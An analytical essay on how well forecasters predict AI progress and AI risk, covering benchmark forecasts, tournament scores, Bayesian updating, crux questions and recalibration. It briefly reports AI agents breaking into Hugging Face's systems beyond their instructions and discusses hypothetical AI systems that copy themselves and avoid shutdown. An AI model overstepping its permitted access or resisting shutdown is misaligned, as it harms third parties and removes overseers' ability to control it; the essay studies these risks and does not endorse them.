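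A reader pointed out in a comment under the announcement that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five by luck about one time in twenty, and the chance is higher if several models try. The experts probably underestimated progress, but one result on 15 problems isn't enough to show by how much.

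Another early result concerns the longest software tasks that AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by the research organisation METR. In the survey that opened on 20 April, experts and superforecasters predicted about 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast for December less than three weeks after the survey opened. Another 10% or so of progress in the more than seven months remaining would also exceed the other two groups' forecasts, so those were likely to be too low as well.

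### A worried crowd forecasts 2025

People who expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts about capabilities, at least over one year. At the end of 2024, the forecasting project AI Digest asked volunteers to predict AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 respondents, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter.

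This is the sort of self-selected group that one might expect to exaggerate. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close, and where they were clearly wrong, they were more often too low:

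| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

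The FrontierMath forecast was good, but it is less impressive than it looks because most respondents answered after a large jump in the best score. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people forecast before the announcement and 275 after. The later group, about two-thirds of the total, had to predict a rise from 24% to 41%, which was much easier than predicting a rise from 2%.

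The results are also less exact than the table suggests. Epoch AI first published 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from about 6 points to nearly 13. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch thinks other models might have scored higher if somebody had tested them.

The clearest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were off by 20 points. Some forecasters had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores because these would draw scrutiny. They misjudged both the companies' behaviour and the technology.

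Some well-informed forecasters instead overestimated progress on benchmarks. Staff at the AI Futures Project, which expects AI progress to be very fast, did well overall. Named employees finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though those who didn't want their names on the leaderboard may have done worse. The staff's weakest forecasts relative to other participants were their overestimates on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Another participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

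She and the crowd both greatly underestimated revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from that higher base, while the threefold growth at the top of many respondents' range would have brought it only to $19.2 billion.

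The crowd underestimated the industry's growth but overestimated how much the public would care about it. It expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. A few respondents predicted more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety concerns would get people's attention.

### Forecasts of danger and of regulation

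The 2025 survey also asked about danger, through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company used this framework to rate its models' abilities in four areas as low, medium, high or critical risk. Epoch AI gives these forecasts and results:

| Rise in OpenAI's risk level during 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
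| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Not settled |

The Brier score for the three settled questions is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. But all three questions resolved yes, which had a 12% chance of happening if the forecasts were right and the questions independent, so the result is only mildly surprising.

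Most of the error comes from the question about weapons. Forecasters doubted that AI would come up with novel threats, and Epoch thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field, and forecasters underestimated how soon that would happen. Epoch compares this with an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with such tasks.

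These questions measure danger rather than harm, since a model may be capable of helping somebody build a weapon even if nobody builds one. OpenAI also decided which level its models had reached, so respondents had to predict the company's judgement and its willingness to report, as well as the technology. The persuasion question has no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

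None of the survey's eleven questions was about whether an AI system would injure anyone, cause a financial loss or enter a computer system without permission. The AI questions among the tournament's 38 settled questions covered only benchmarks and other signs of progress. So neither record shows whether these forecasters anticipated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The closest evidence is that the survey's respondents had underestimated AI's hacking ability on Cybench. Correcting that error would have made such a break-in seem more feasible, but forecasters would still have had to guess how often agents exceed their instructions and how well companies contain them.

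There is slightly more evidence on laws and politics, but it's hard to use. Metaculus' 2023 review included questions on AI laws and export bans but didn't report separate scores for them. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. These predictions are self-graded and have no probabilities attached, so the 48% hit rate could reflect either poor forecasting or a choice of bold predictions.

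The individual verdicts also depend heavily on the grader. One prediction for 2026 was that local opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some of the midterm elections. The State of AI Report rated it partly right before the elections, because opposition had become a campaign issue and critics had won primaries. A forecasting platform with strict rules would have had to wait for the results.

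Some questions about AI risk can be settled without any harm occurring, because they ask what people will think of the risk. One example is Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a market on AI Impacts' next survey that was still open in May 2026. It resolves yes only if the survey's median is above 5%. The 2023 median was exactly 5%, so the market would have resolved no if its creator had counted that survey as the next one, but in March the creator had chosen to wait for the December 2024 survey.

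The December 2024 survey's median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment doesn't settle the market either, because Manifold's question depends on another part of the survey. In that part, researchers divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". AI Impacts treats this as a similar but separate check on respondents' views. One trader argued that the median might stay at 5% even if researchers became more worried, because 5% is such a natural round number.

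### Do errors about harm run the same way?

Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its dangers. A forecast of harm also depends on how often they expect a dangerous ability to lead to damage, and overestimating that can cancel out the first error. The 2025 survey gives some support to the view that forecasters underestimate both, since the crowd set too low a probability on the weapons threshold.

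Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of reaching some dangerous ability next year, and a 20% chance of a serious accident if it does. Assuming no accident can happen without the ability, her forecast for an accident is 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. AI then reaches the ability. If her 20% estimate was right, the probability of an accident is now 20% and her 6% forecast was too low. If accidents actually follow only 2% of the time, her forecast was three times too high, even though she had underestimated AI's progress.

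We can learn a good deal about the first number from the settled questions, but almost nothing about the second. There is some reason to think people overestimate the second, because the 2025 crowd expected a much stronger public reaction to AI than occurred, and public reaction is also a step from technology to society. But the same crowd underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would turn into revenue, and neither public reaction nor revenue is a good stand-in for accidents.

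Only resolved questions about harm can show whether those errors make the forecasts too high or too low, and it would take many of them. If forecasters correctly give each of ten independent disasters a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none happens. If the true chance of each is 1%, there is a 90% chance that none happens. Seeing none of the ten would therefore raise the odds of the 1% figure relative to the 10% figure by a factor of only about 2.6.

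Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, while Laplace's rule, counting from 2016, gave about 31%. The outcome will be one test of the two forecasts. If the event happens, the users will have given it 2.6 times the probability that Laplace's rule did. If it doesn't, Laplace's rule will have given that outcome about 3.5 times the probability that the users did.

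## Does accuracy on short-term questions show whose long-term forecast to trust?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but if people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eighty, we could identify them now and adopt their estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. The most direct test of this idea found no pattern, but it was too small to rule one out.

### Accurate forecasters don't share a view of the risk

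The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes in its 2022 tournament correlated with their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants had no distinctive view of these risks that others could adopt.

This test can't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because it compares short-term accuracy with people's forecasts for 2100, not with how accurate those forecasts are. Suppose the true risk is 1%. Skilled forecasters all say roughly 1%, while half of the unskilled ones say 0.1% and the other half say 10%. Skill then carries over perfectly to the long-term question, but it has no correlation with how high a forecast ranks, because the unskilled forecasters miss equally often in both directions.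 The skill would show up in the spread of the forecasts, with skilled forecasters agreeing more closely.

The test could also have missed a real correlation. After dropouts, about 110 people finished the tournament, and in a group that size, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.19 in either direction. Luck in the scores also makes a real correlation look smaller. If lasting skill accounted for 30% of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.35 between skill and belief would appear as 0.35 × √0.3, or about 0.19. The 30% is only a guess, but the result probably rules out a strong correlation, while a moderate one remains possible.

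Luck matters a lot with so few questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) considers a tournament of 100 questions whose true probabilities are all 50%. A forecaster who knows this scores 0.25. A rival who misses by 10 points every time, at random in either direction, scores 0.16 or 0.36 on each question, for an average of 0.26. The rival still beats the first forecaster in about one tournament in seven, and in almost one in three when there are 38 questions. The paper concludes that 100 questions aren't enough to reveal differences in long-term accuracy.

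The 38 questions also covered very different subjects. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI progress but worse on hydrogen and carbon capture, so a single score could hide skill specific to AI.

A smaller test, with a different measure of accuracy, had a similar result. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed people about computers that might have experiences of their own, and asked them to predict how others with the same kind of expertise would answer. It compared accuracy on two of these predictions with the participants' other answers. Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce two or three on average, and four or more about a quarter of the time if the answers were independent. The more accurate participants tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but predicting colleagues' answers well doesn't show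 that someone's own forecasts are right, because she may share her colleagues' mistakes.

### How quickly accuracy fades

We can also ask whether forecasts stay accurate as the horizon lengthens. These are average Brier scores for Metaculus's Community Prediction at different times before a question resolved, from a count that included about 1,700 questions:

| Time before resolution | All questions | AI questions |
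|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710 questions) | 0.198 (46) |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | None |

The crowd's year-ahead forecasts on AI were no better than saying 50% every time, but with only 13 questions, this is weak evidence against using the same crowd's forecasts for 2100. A perfectly calibrated crowd that said either 25% or 75% on each question would have about a 20% chance of leaning the wrong way on at least five of them. Five such misses give a Brier score of about 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

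The rows also contain different questions, because only a question that stays open for a year can have a forecast from a year before it resolves. On AI questions, the performance-weighted Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 a year ahead and 0.128 at resolution, where lower is better. Forecasters had less information a year ahead, so the better score probably means that the 13 long-running questions were easier for that method than the other 33.

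There is hardly any usable record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for one on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Most of the old forecasts he found came without probabilities, and many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it isn't clear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 was precise, but checking it took guesswork because the available sources had no figures for that exact year.

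Muehlhauser also notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that made superforecasters famous, looked only one to six months ahead. He found that expert accuracy fell towards chance in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but by less than he had assumed. He had heard people cite that research as proof that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years.

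In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock's team had collected in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants had estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997 they also forecast secessions and border changes.

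On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other participants 0.057. On borders, the scores were 0.097 and 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors grew with the forecast horizon on both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast on borders.

Some of that growth occurs because more of the events happen over longer periods, not because forecasters lose skill. After five years, only one of the 42 nuclear questions had come true, but after 25 years five had. A forecaster who knew only those frequencies in advance would have scored 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25, a worsening of about 0.004 a year. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that participants' scores worsened by only 0.002 a year. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists easily beat both forecasts based on those frequencies and a rule that always predicts no change.

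This is the best evidence that long-range skill exists, and that specialist knowledge can help over decades. But the samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 (four of them nuclear specialists) and 34 in 1997 (11 of them nuclear specialists). Tetlock and colleagues also left out any subject where less than 5% of cases changed over 25 years, which excludes anything like human extinction. When they tested how the scores would change if history had gone differently, a single rare event was enough to change the result. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

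Long horizons can also bring out a mistake that short questions don't reveal. Suppose two forecasters both see a 0.2% chance of extinction by AI in every five-year period. Over 75 years, this adds up to

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3%

One forecaster does the calculation, while the other stays close to her first number and says 0.4%. Their records on five-year questions would be identical, but their forecasts for the century would differ by a factor of more than seven, almost as much as those of the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that people often underestimate how fast risk accumulates. There is no evidence that this error explains the gap in the tournament, and superforecasters are probably less prone to it than most people.

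### Updating on the four AI results

Individual scores aren't the only way to use the settled questions. We can also ask which group's picture of AI the results support. The tournament's experts gave each of the four AI results a higher probability than superforecasters did. Bayes' theorem says how far this should move a reader:

new odds = old odds × (probability on the experts' view / probability on the superforecasters' view)

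If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities:

Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.0020

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031

Treating the four results as independent gives a ratio of about 65 to 1, but they share a cause, so it's better to treat them as one event. Using each group's average probability, the ratio is then 24.6/9.7, or about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is probably a little higher because the four tests don't measure exactly the same ability, but it should be much closer to 2.5 than to 65.

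Suppose a reader starts out undecided between the experts' 3% for extinction by AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%, and lets the AI results decide how much weight each gets:

| How the reader counts the results | Odds for the experts | Weight on the experts | Combined probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1.7% |
| As one event | 2.5 to 1 | 72% | 2.3% |
| As four independent events | 65 to 1 | 98% | 3.0% |

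Even the most extreme treatment doesn't double an undecided reader's estimate, because that estimate starts fairly close to the experts' 3%. A reader who starts nearly certain that the superforecasters are right would change their estimate by a larger proportion.

The next questions to be settled in the tournament could be more informative, but only if something surprising happens. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the odds in favour of the experts are multiplied by 9, whereas if he doesn't, they fall by only about 8%.

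### From capability to catastrophe

The table depends on the assumption that a group's forecast of extinction deserves more trust because its forecast of AI progress was better. The four results can't support that assumption. No mathematics test measures what very capable systems would try to do, or whether people could stop them.

People can agree that highly capable AI is coming and still disagree about how dangerous it is. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a later project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. But the two groups gave similar chances, 88% and 90% respectively, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.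 If we assume the danger comes only from such systems, the risk once they exist is about 28% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics, a disagreement that faster progress on benchmarks can't settle.

Short-term questions could still settle some of the dispute, because the groups may disagree about when these systems will arrive, or how powerful they will be when they pass the threshold. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Very bad outcomes included extinction and cases where AI halves the population and greatly reduces wellbeing. So the sceptics also think AI could be dangerous, but they mostly expect the danger later, and evidence that AI is arriving early should worry them.

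When the tournament's superforecasters assumed that AGI or something similar would arrive by 2070, their probability of extinction by AI more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to at least 1.5%. Roughly speaking, if they fully conceded the argument about the speed of AI progress, they would close a little under half of the gap to the experts' 3%, or somewhat more if the increase was well above fourfold.

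To cover the rest, we'd need a reason to think that people who foresee AI's abilities also foresee its effects. One possible reason is that someone who understood why language models would improve may also understand why they disobey instructions. But someone who expects superhuman AI by 2030 and thinks it will be perfectly safe would have done just as well on the four benchmarks as someone who expects it to kill everyone. The results favour both of them over the superforecasters but can't help us choose between them.

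### How many questions would be enough?

A better test would use questions about harm, where one side says 3% and the other 0.38%. Each time such an event happens, the odds move by 3/0.38, or 7.9 to 1, towards the 3% forecaster. Each time it doesn't, they move by 99.62/97, or 1.027 to 1, towards the 0.38% forecaster. We can average the logarithms of these ratios to find how much evidence to expect from one question:

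If 3% is right: 0.03 × ln 7.9 − 0.97 × ln 1.027 ≈ 0.036

If 0.38% is right: 0.9962 × ln 1.027 − 0.0038 × ln 7.9 ≈ 0.019

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.0. Reaching it would take about 83 independent questions on average if the higher number is right, and about 160 if the lower one is. Strong evidence for the sceptical forecaster takes longer because each non-event adds only a little, so even an unbroken run of them needs 113 questions to reach 20 to 1.

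These are averages, so they don't guarantee a clear answer. With 83 questions and a true rate of 3%, the odds pass 20 to 1 only if at least three events happen, which has a 46% chance. The figure of about 390 questions under the logarithmic score is much larger because it came from a stricter requirement, that the expected gap be twice its standard error.

Independent questions will also be hard to find. A hundred questions about AI accidents in 2028 might all depend on the same few models and companies. If every ten questions carried as much information as one independent question, the number of questions needed would rise to between 800 and 1,600. A question also can't show which of two forecasters is more accurate if both gave the same probability, and in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the short-term questions.

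The extinction question itself will contribute almost nothing. If humanity reaches 2100, the superforecasters will have earned odds of 1.027 to 1.

### Does forecasting skill transfer?

Some people still trust forecasters with a good short-term record because they think it is a better guide to whom to believe than job titles, confidence or fame, even if it doesn't prove that someone can forecast accurately 75 years ahead. Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of future biological catastrophes.

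There is reasonable evidence that good forecasters are skilled and not just lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* describes superforecasters who stayed accurate for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many subjects, when lucky winners should have fallen back towards the average. It still says that the assumption behind selecting them deserves scrutiny. In AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters were more intelligent, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also had training in probability, worked in teams, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. There is no obvious reason why these advantages would stop helping with forecasts more than a year ahead.

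The opposing view is that forecasting skill comes from feedback, which nobody can get on human extinction. Karger and Tetlock, who later helped run the 2022 tournament, made much the same point with Atanasov in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They write that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* goes further and says the tournament's long-range forecasts "read more like opinion polls".

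Giving extra weight to forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions would do no harm on average if their skill simply failed to carry over to long-term ones. But it would make the combined forecast worse if their accuracy came partly from a habit that fails on AI, such as expecting little change.

Forecasters with good track records disagree about AI, so a good record alone is not enough to decide whose long-term forecast to trust. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, has expected more dramatic change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

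The critics seem right about the choice between 3% and 0.38%, because no existing record is long enough or close enough to the subject. Their argument is weaker for the intermediate steps. Superforecasters and experts have both forecast how fast AI will improve, and people can check those forecasts within a few years, so a record on such questions deserves real weight in judging the next forecast of AI progress. Neither group has a record on the step from very capable AI to extinction, and Karger says that both may be wrong.

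## Which methods could test or improve these forecasts before the outcome is known?

Nobody has a forecasting record on the step from very capable AI to extinction, so researchers have looked for other ways to check the forecasts. They can have people with opposing views debate, score forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers, adjust the forecasts for who takes part and for past errors, or ask language models instead of people.

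### Structured argument

Discussion in the 2022 tournament left specialists and superforecasters about as far apart as before, although sharing evidence and reasoning well should bring people's probabilities closer together. Karger and colleagues note that the persistent gap would be puzzling if participants had been updating methodically on clues about the distant future. But participants also had to consider nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so they may not have got far enough into the arguments about AI.

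The organisers' next study dealt with most of that objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. This was the project Karger discussed in his interview. Its 22 participants read, forecast and debated for eight weeks in April and May 2023. In the study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

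| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| When AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' median was still less than a hundredth of the concerned group's. Many participants also said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. Some of the fall from 25% to 20% may be a statistical effect, since people picked for their extreme views tend to give less extreme answers when asked again.

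The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason they disagreed. The groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

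One commenter on the study suggests that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever arguments they prefer. Another replies that this is probably the explanation, but that relying on theory still counts heavily against the concerned group, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one failed to persuade people selected for their good forecasting records. That's a fair point, but it assumes that people who are good at short-term forecasting are also good at judging this kind of argument. The sceptics' case also left most of the specialists' concern intact. The study recruited these specialists through referrals from its funder and the effective altruism community, so other specialists might have been easier to persuade.

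### Crux questions

The participants also looked for crux questions, near-term questions whose answers would greatly change their long-term forecasts. For each candidate, a participant estimates the chance of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe after each answer. If the two conditional probabilities are the same, the question is useless to her. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk at 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030.

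A question can matter a great deal to both sides and still not be expected to bring them together. Take an invented example, in which two forecasters consider whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down:

| | Forecast now | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 20% | 40% | 26% | 16% |
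| Sceptic | 0.12% | 10% | 0.84% | 0.04% |

Each forecaster's current forecast equals the average of the forecasts she would make after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by her own chances of those answers, because someone who expected to be more worried next year should be more worried already. If both forecasters gave the same chance of a "yes", the expected gap between them would therefore stay the same. It shrinks here only because they disagree about the crux itself. The gap is now 19.9 percentage points. After the answer, it should average 19.6 points using the worried forecaster's 40% chance of a "yes", and 16.9 points using the sceptic's 10%.

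The real cruxes did about as badly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the best would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The institute suggests that a much better question may not exist, because if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

The choice of cruxes also depends on how disagreement is measured. In the example, a "yes" widens the gap to 25.2 points, but the ratio of the worried forecaster's probability to the sceptic's falls from 167 to 31. That answer therefore counts as a success only if disagreement is measured by ratio.

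One of the strongest cruxes is whether METR or a similar group will find dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous replication and avoiding shutdown, by 2030. Sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. If no such capabilities are found, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have progressed for years without them appearing. The two groups' other cruxes mostly differed. The concerned group's best ones were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI progress were weak cruxes for both.

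Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That's reasonable if the peers have looked at new evidence. But if everyone is waiting for everyone else, the whole group can keep their views for years or change them all at once.

Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real demonstration of harmful behaviour, but it needn't settle the METR question, because breaking into another company's systems isn't the same as replicating or resisting shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts now would be useful, because they recorded in advance how various events would change their minds, and researchers could compare those expected changes with the actual ones.

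### Scoring forecasters against each other

Organisers can score intersubjective forecasts, which predict other people's answers, as soon as those answers are in. In reciprocal scoring, two groups each forecast the other group's median. Write m for a participant's forecast and M for the other group's median. Her penalty is

(m − M)²

and she keeps it lowest, on average, by reporting the mean of the values she thinks M might take. If she believes the other group is careful, honest and has the same evidence, she should expect its median to be close to her own best estimate. She then has a reason to work hard on a question about 2100 and report what she finds.

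The rule stops rewarding honesty when a forecaster expects the others to be wrong. Suppose the evidence supports 12%, but everybody knows of a survey estimate of 5%. If each group expects the other to repeat the survey estimate, both report 5% and neither receives a penalty. A forecaster who reports 12% receives a penalty of 0.07², or 0.0049. This could easily happen with AI, since the tournament's background material listed several earlier estimates of 5%.

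Researchers can test the method on ordinary questions by scoring some forecasters against the outcome and others against each other's answers, then comparing the two groups' accuracy. A good result wouldn't remove the danger of conformity in forecasts of extinction, because people who expect their peers to be accurate on ordinary questions have usually seen those peers proved right.

The tournament asked participants to predict the answers of both superforecasters and experts. Those who did this best had much lower forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports:

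| | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to prefer their lower forecasts. A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone with an unusual view will predict others' views badly. Suppose every expert guesses that the experts' median lies halfway between her own forecast and the real median of 6%. An expert at 32% guesses 19% and misses by 13 points, while an expert at 1.1% guesses 3.55% and misses by about 2.5, so the second seems far more perceptive even though both made the same mistake.

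The scale also affects this comparison. In ratio terms, 32% and 1.1% are about equally far from 6%, because 32% is 5.3 times 6% and 6% is 5.5 times 1.1%. In percentage points, a forecast below 6% can miss it by at most 6, because probabilities stop at zero. So the pattern may show that the best predictors understood the debate better, or only that low forecasts were closer to the medians.

Readers can also mistake an intersubjective forecast for an ordinary probability. This happened with LEAP's 23% for rapid AI progress, which was a predicted share of the panel's votes. One forecaster might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 30% chance that 65% will choose it and a 70% chance that only 5% will. Both expect 23% on average, but only the second thinks "rapid" could get a majority. Critics compared the mistake to reading a forecast that a candidate will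 get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning. The organisers changed the wording, but nobody can recover the probabilities from the answers.

### Reweighting the participants

If a platform attracts too many worried people, it could give each of their forecasts less weight. Pollsters routinely do this when their sample has too many graduates or pensioners. Suppose 100 people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and 60 of them regularly read about AI risk. To estimate the average forecast of a population in which only 10% do, the platform could give those 60 forecasts a combined weight of 10%.

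| | Participants | Share of target population | Mean forecast | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular readers | 60 | 10% | 12% | 10/60 = 0.17 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 90% | 3% | 90/40 = 2.25 |

The unweighted mean is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 3% = 8.4%. After reweighting, it is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.9%.

This works only if the 40 others resemble the people they stand in for. But they chose to join a forecasting site and answer a question about AI, so they are probably more worried than other people who don't read about the subject. If non-readers outside the platform think the risk is 1%, the population mean is 2.1%, and reweighting removes 4.5 of the 6.3 percentage points of bias. Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier, because some forecasters now count for much more than others. With these weights, 100 forecasters provide about as much information as 49 equally weighted ones.

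LEAP's organisers already weight their sample of the public to match the US population. But most people in the sample were especially engaged participants in earlier research, and weighting by traits such as age or education doesn't correct for that engagement.

Metaculus and Manifold would have to publish much more before anybody could do this for their AI questions:

- each forecaster's current and past forecasts on the question, under an anonymous code, or each trader's bets and holdings
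- a few traits such as age, country and occupation, and whether the person works on AI or AI safety
- how the person found the platform, and which other subjects they forecast on
- the same traits, and ideally the same forecast, for a random sample of the target population

The last item is the hardest to collect, and platforms can't get it from their own records. Publishing so much detail might also let readers identify individual users, particularly on questions with a few dozen forecasters. The adversarial collaboration did publish anonymised data, so this is possible on a small scale.

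Reweighting also requires choosing a target population, such as the public, AI researchers or everyone with a good forecasting record. Each choice would give a different estimate of what that population believes, which may not be close to the true risk.

### Correcting past errors

Recalibration leaves the participants alone and changes their numbers. If events that a crowd gives 80% have happened only 70% of the time, a platform can publish 70% when the crowd next says 80%. A common version works on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

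corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The platform chooses a and b so that the formula would have worked best on settled questions. A value of b above 1 makes forecasts more extreme and suits an underconfident crowd, while a value below 1 pulls them towards 50%. With a at zero, the correction has these effects:

| Original forecast | b = 0.8 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 35% |
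| 3% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.38% | 1.1% | 0.02% |

The corrected versions of a 40% forecast are fairly close to each other, but those of a 3% forecast differ by a factor of eleven. An error in b that barely affects forecasts on ordinary questions can therefore greatly change a forecast of extinction. Choosing b well for small probabilities would require many settled questions about rare disasters, which nobody has.

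Forecasters can't safely apply a correction from other subjects to AI alignment. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Metaculus's general correction has already failed on AI questions, where it made some forecasts worse by making them more confident.

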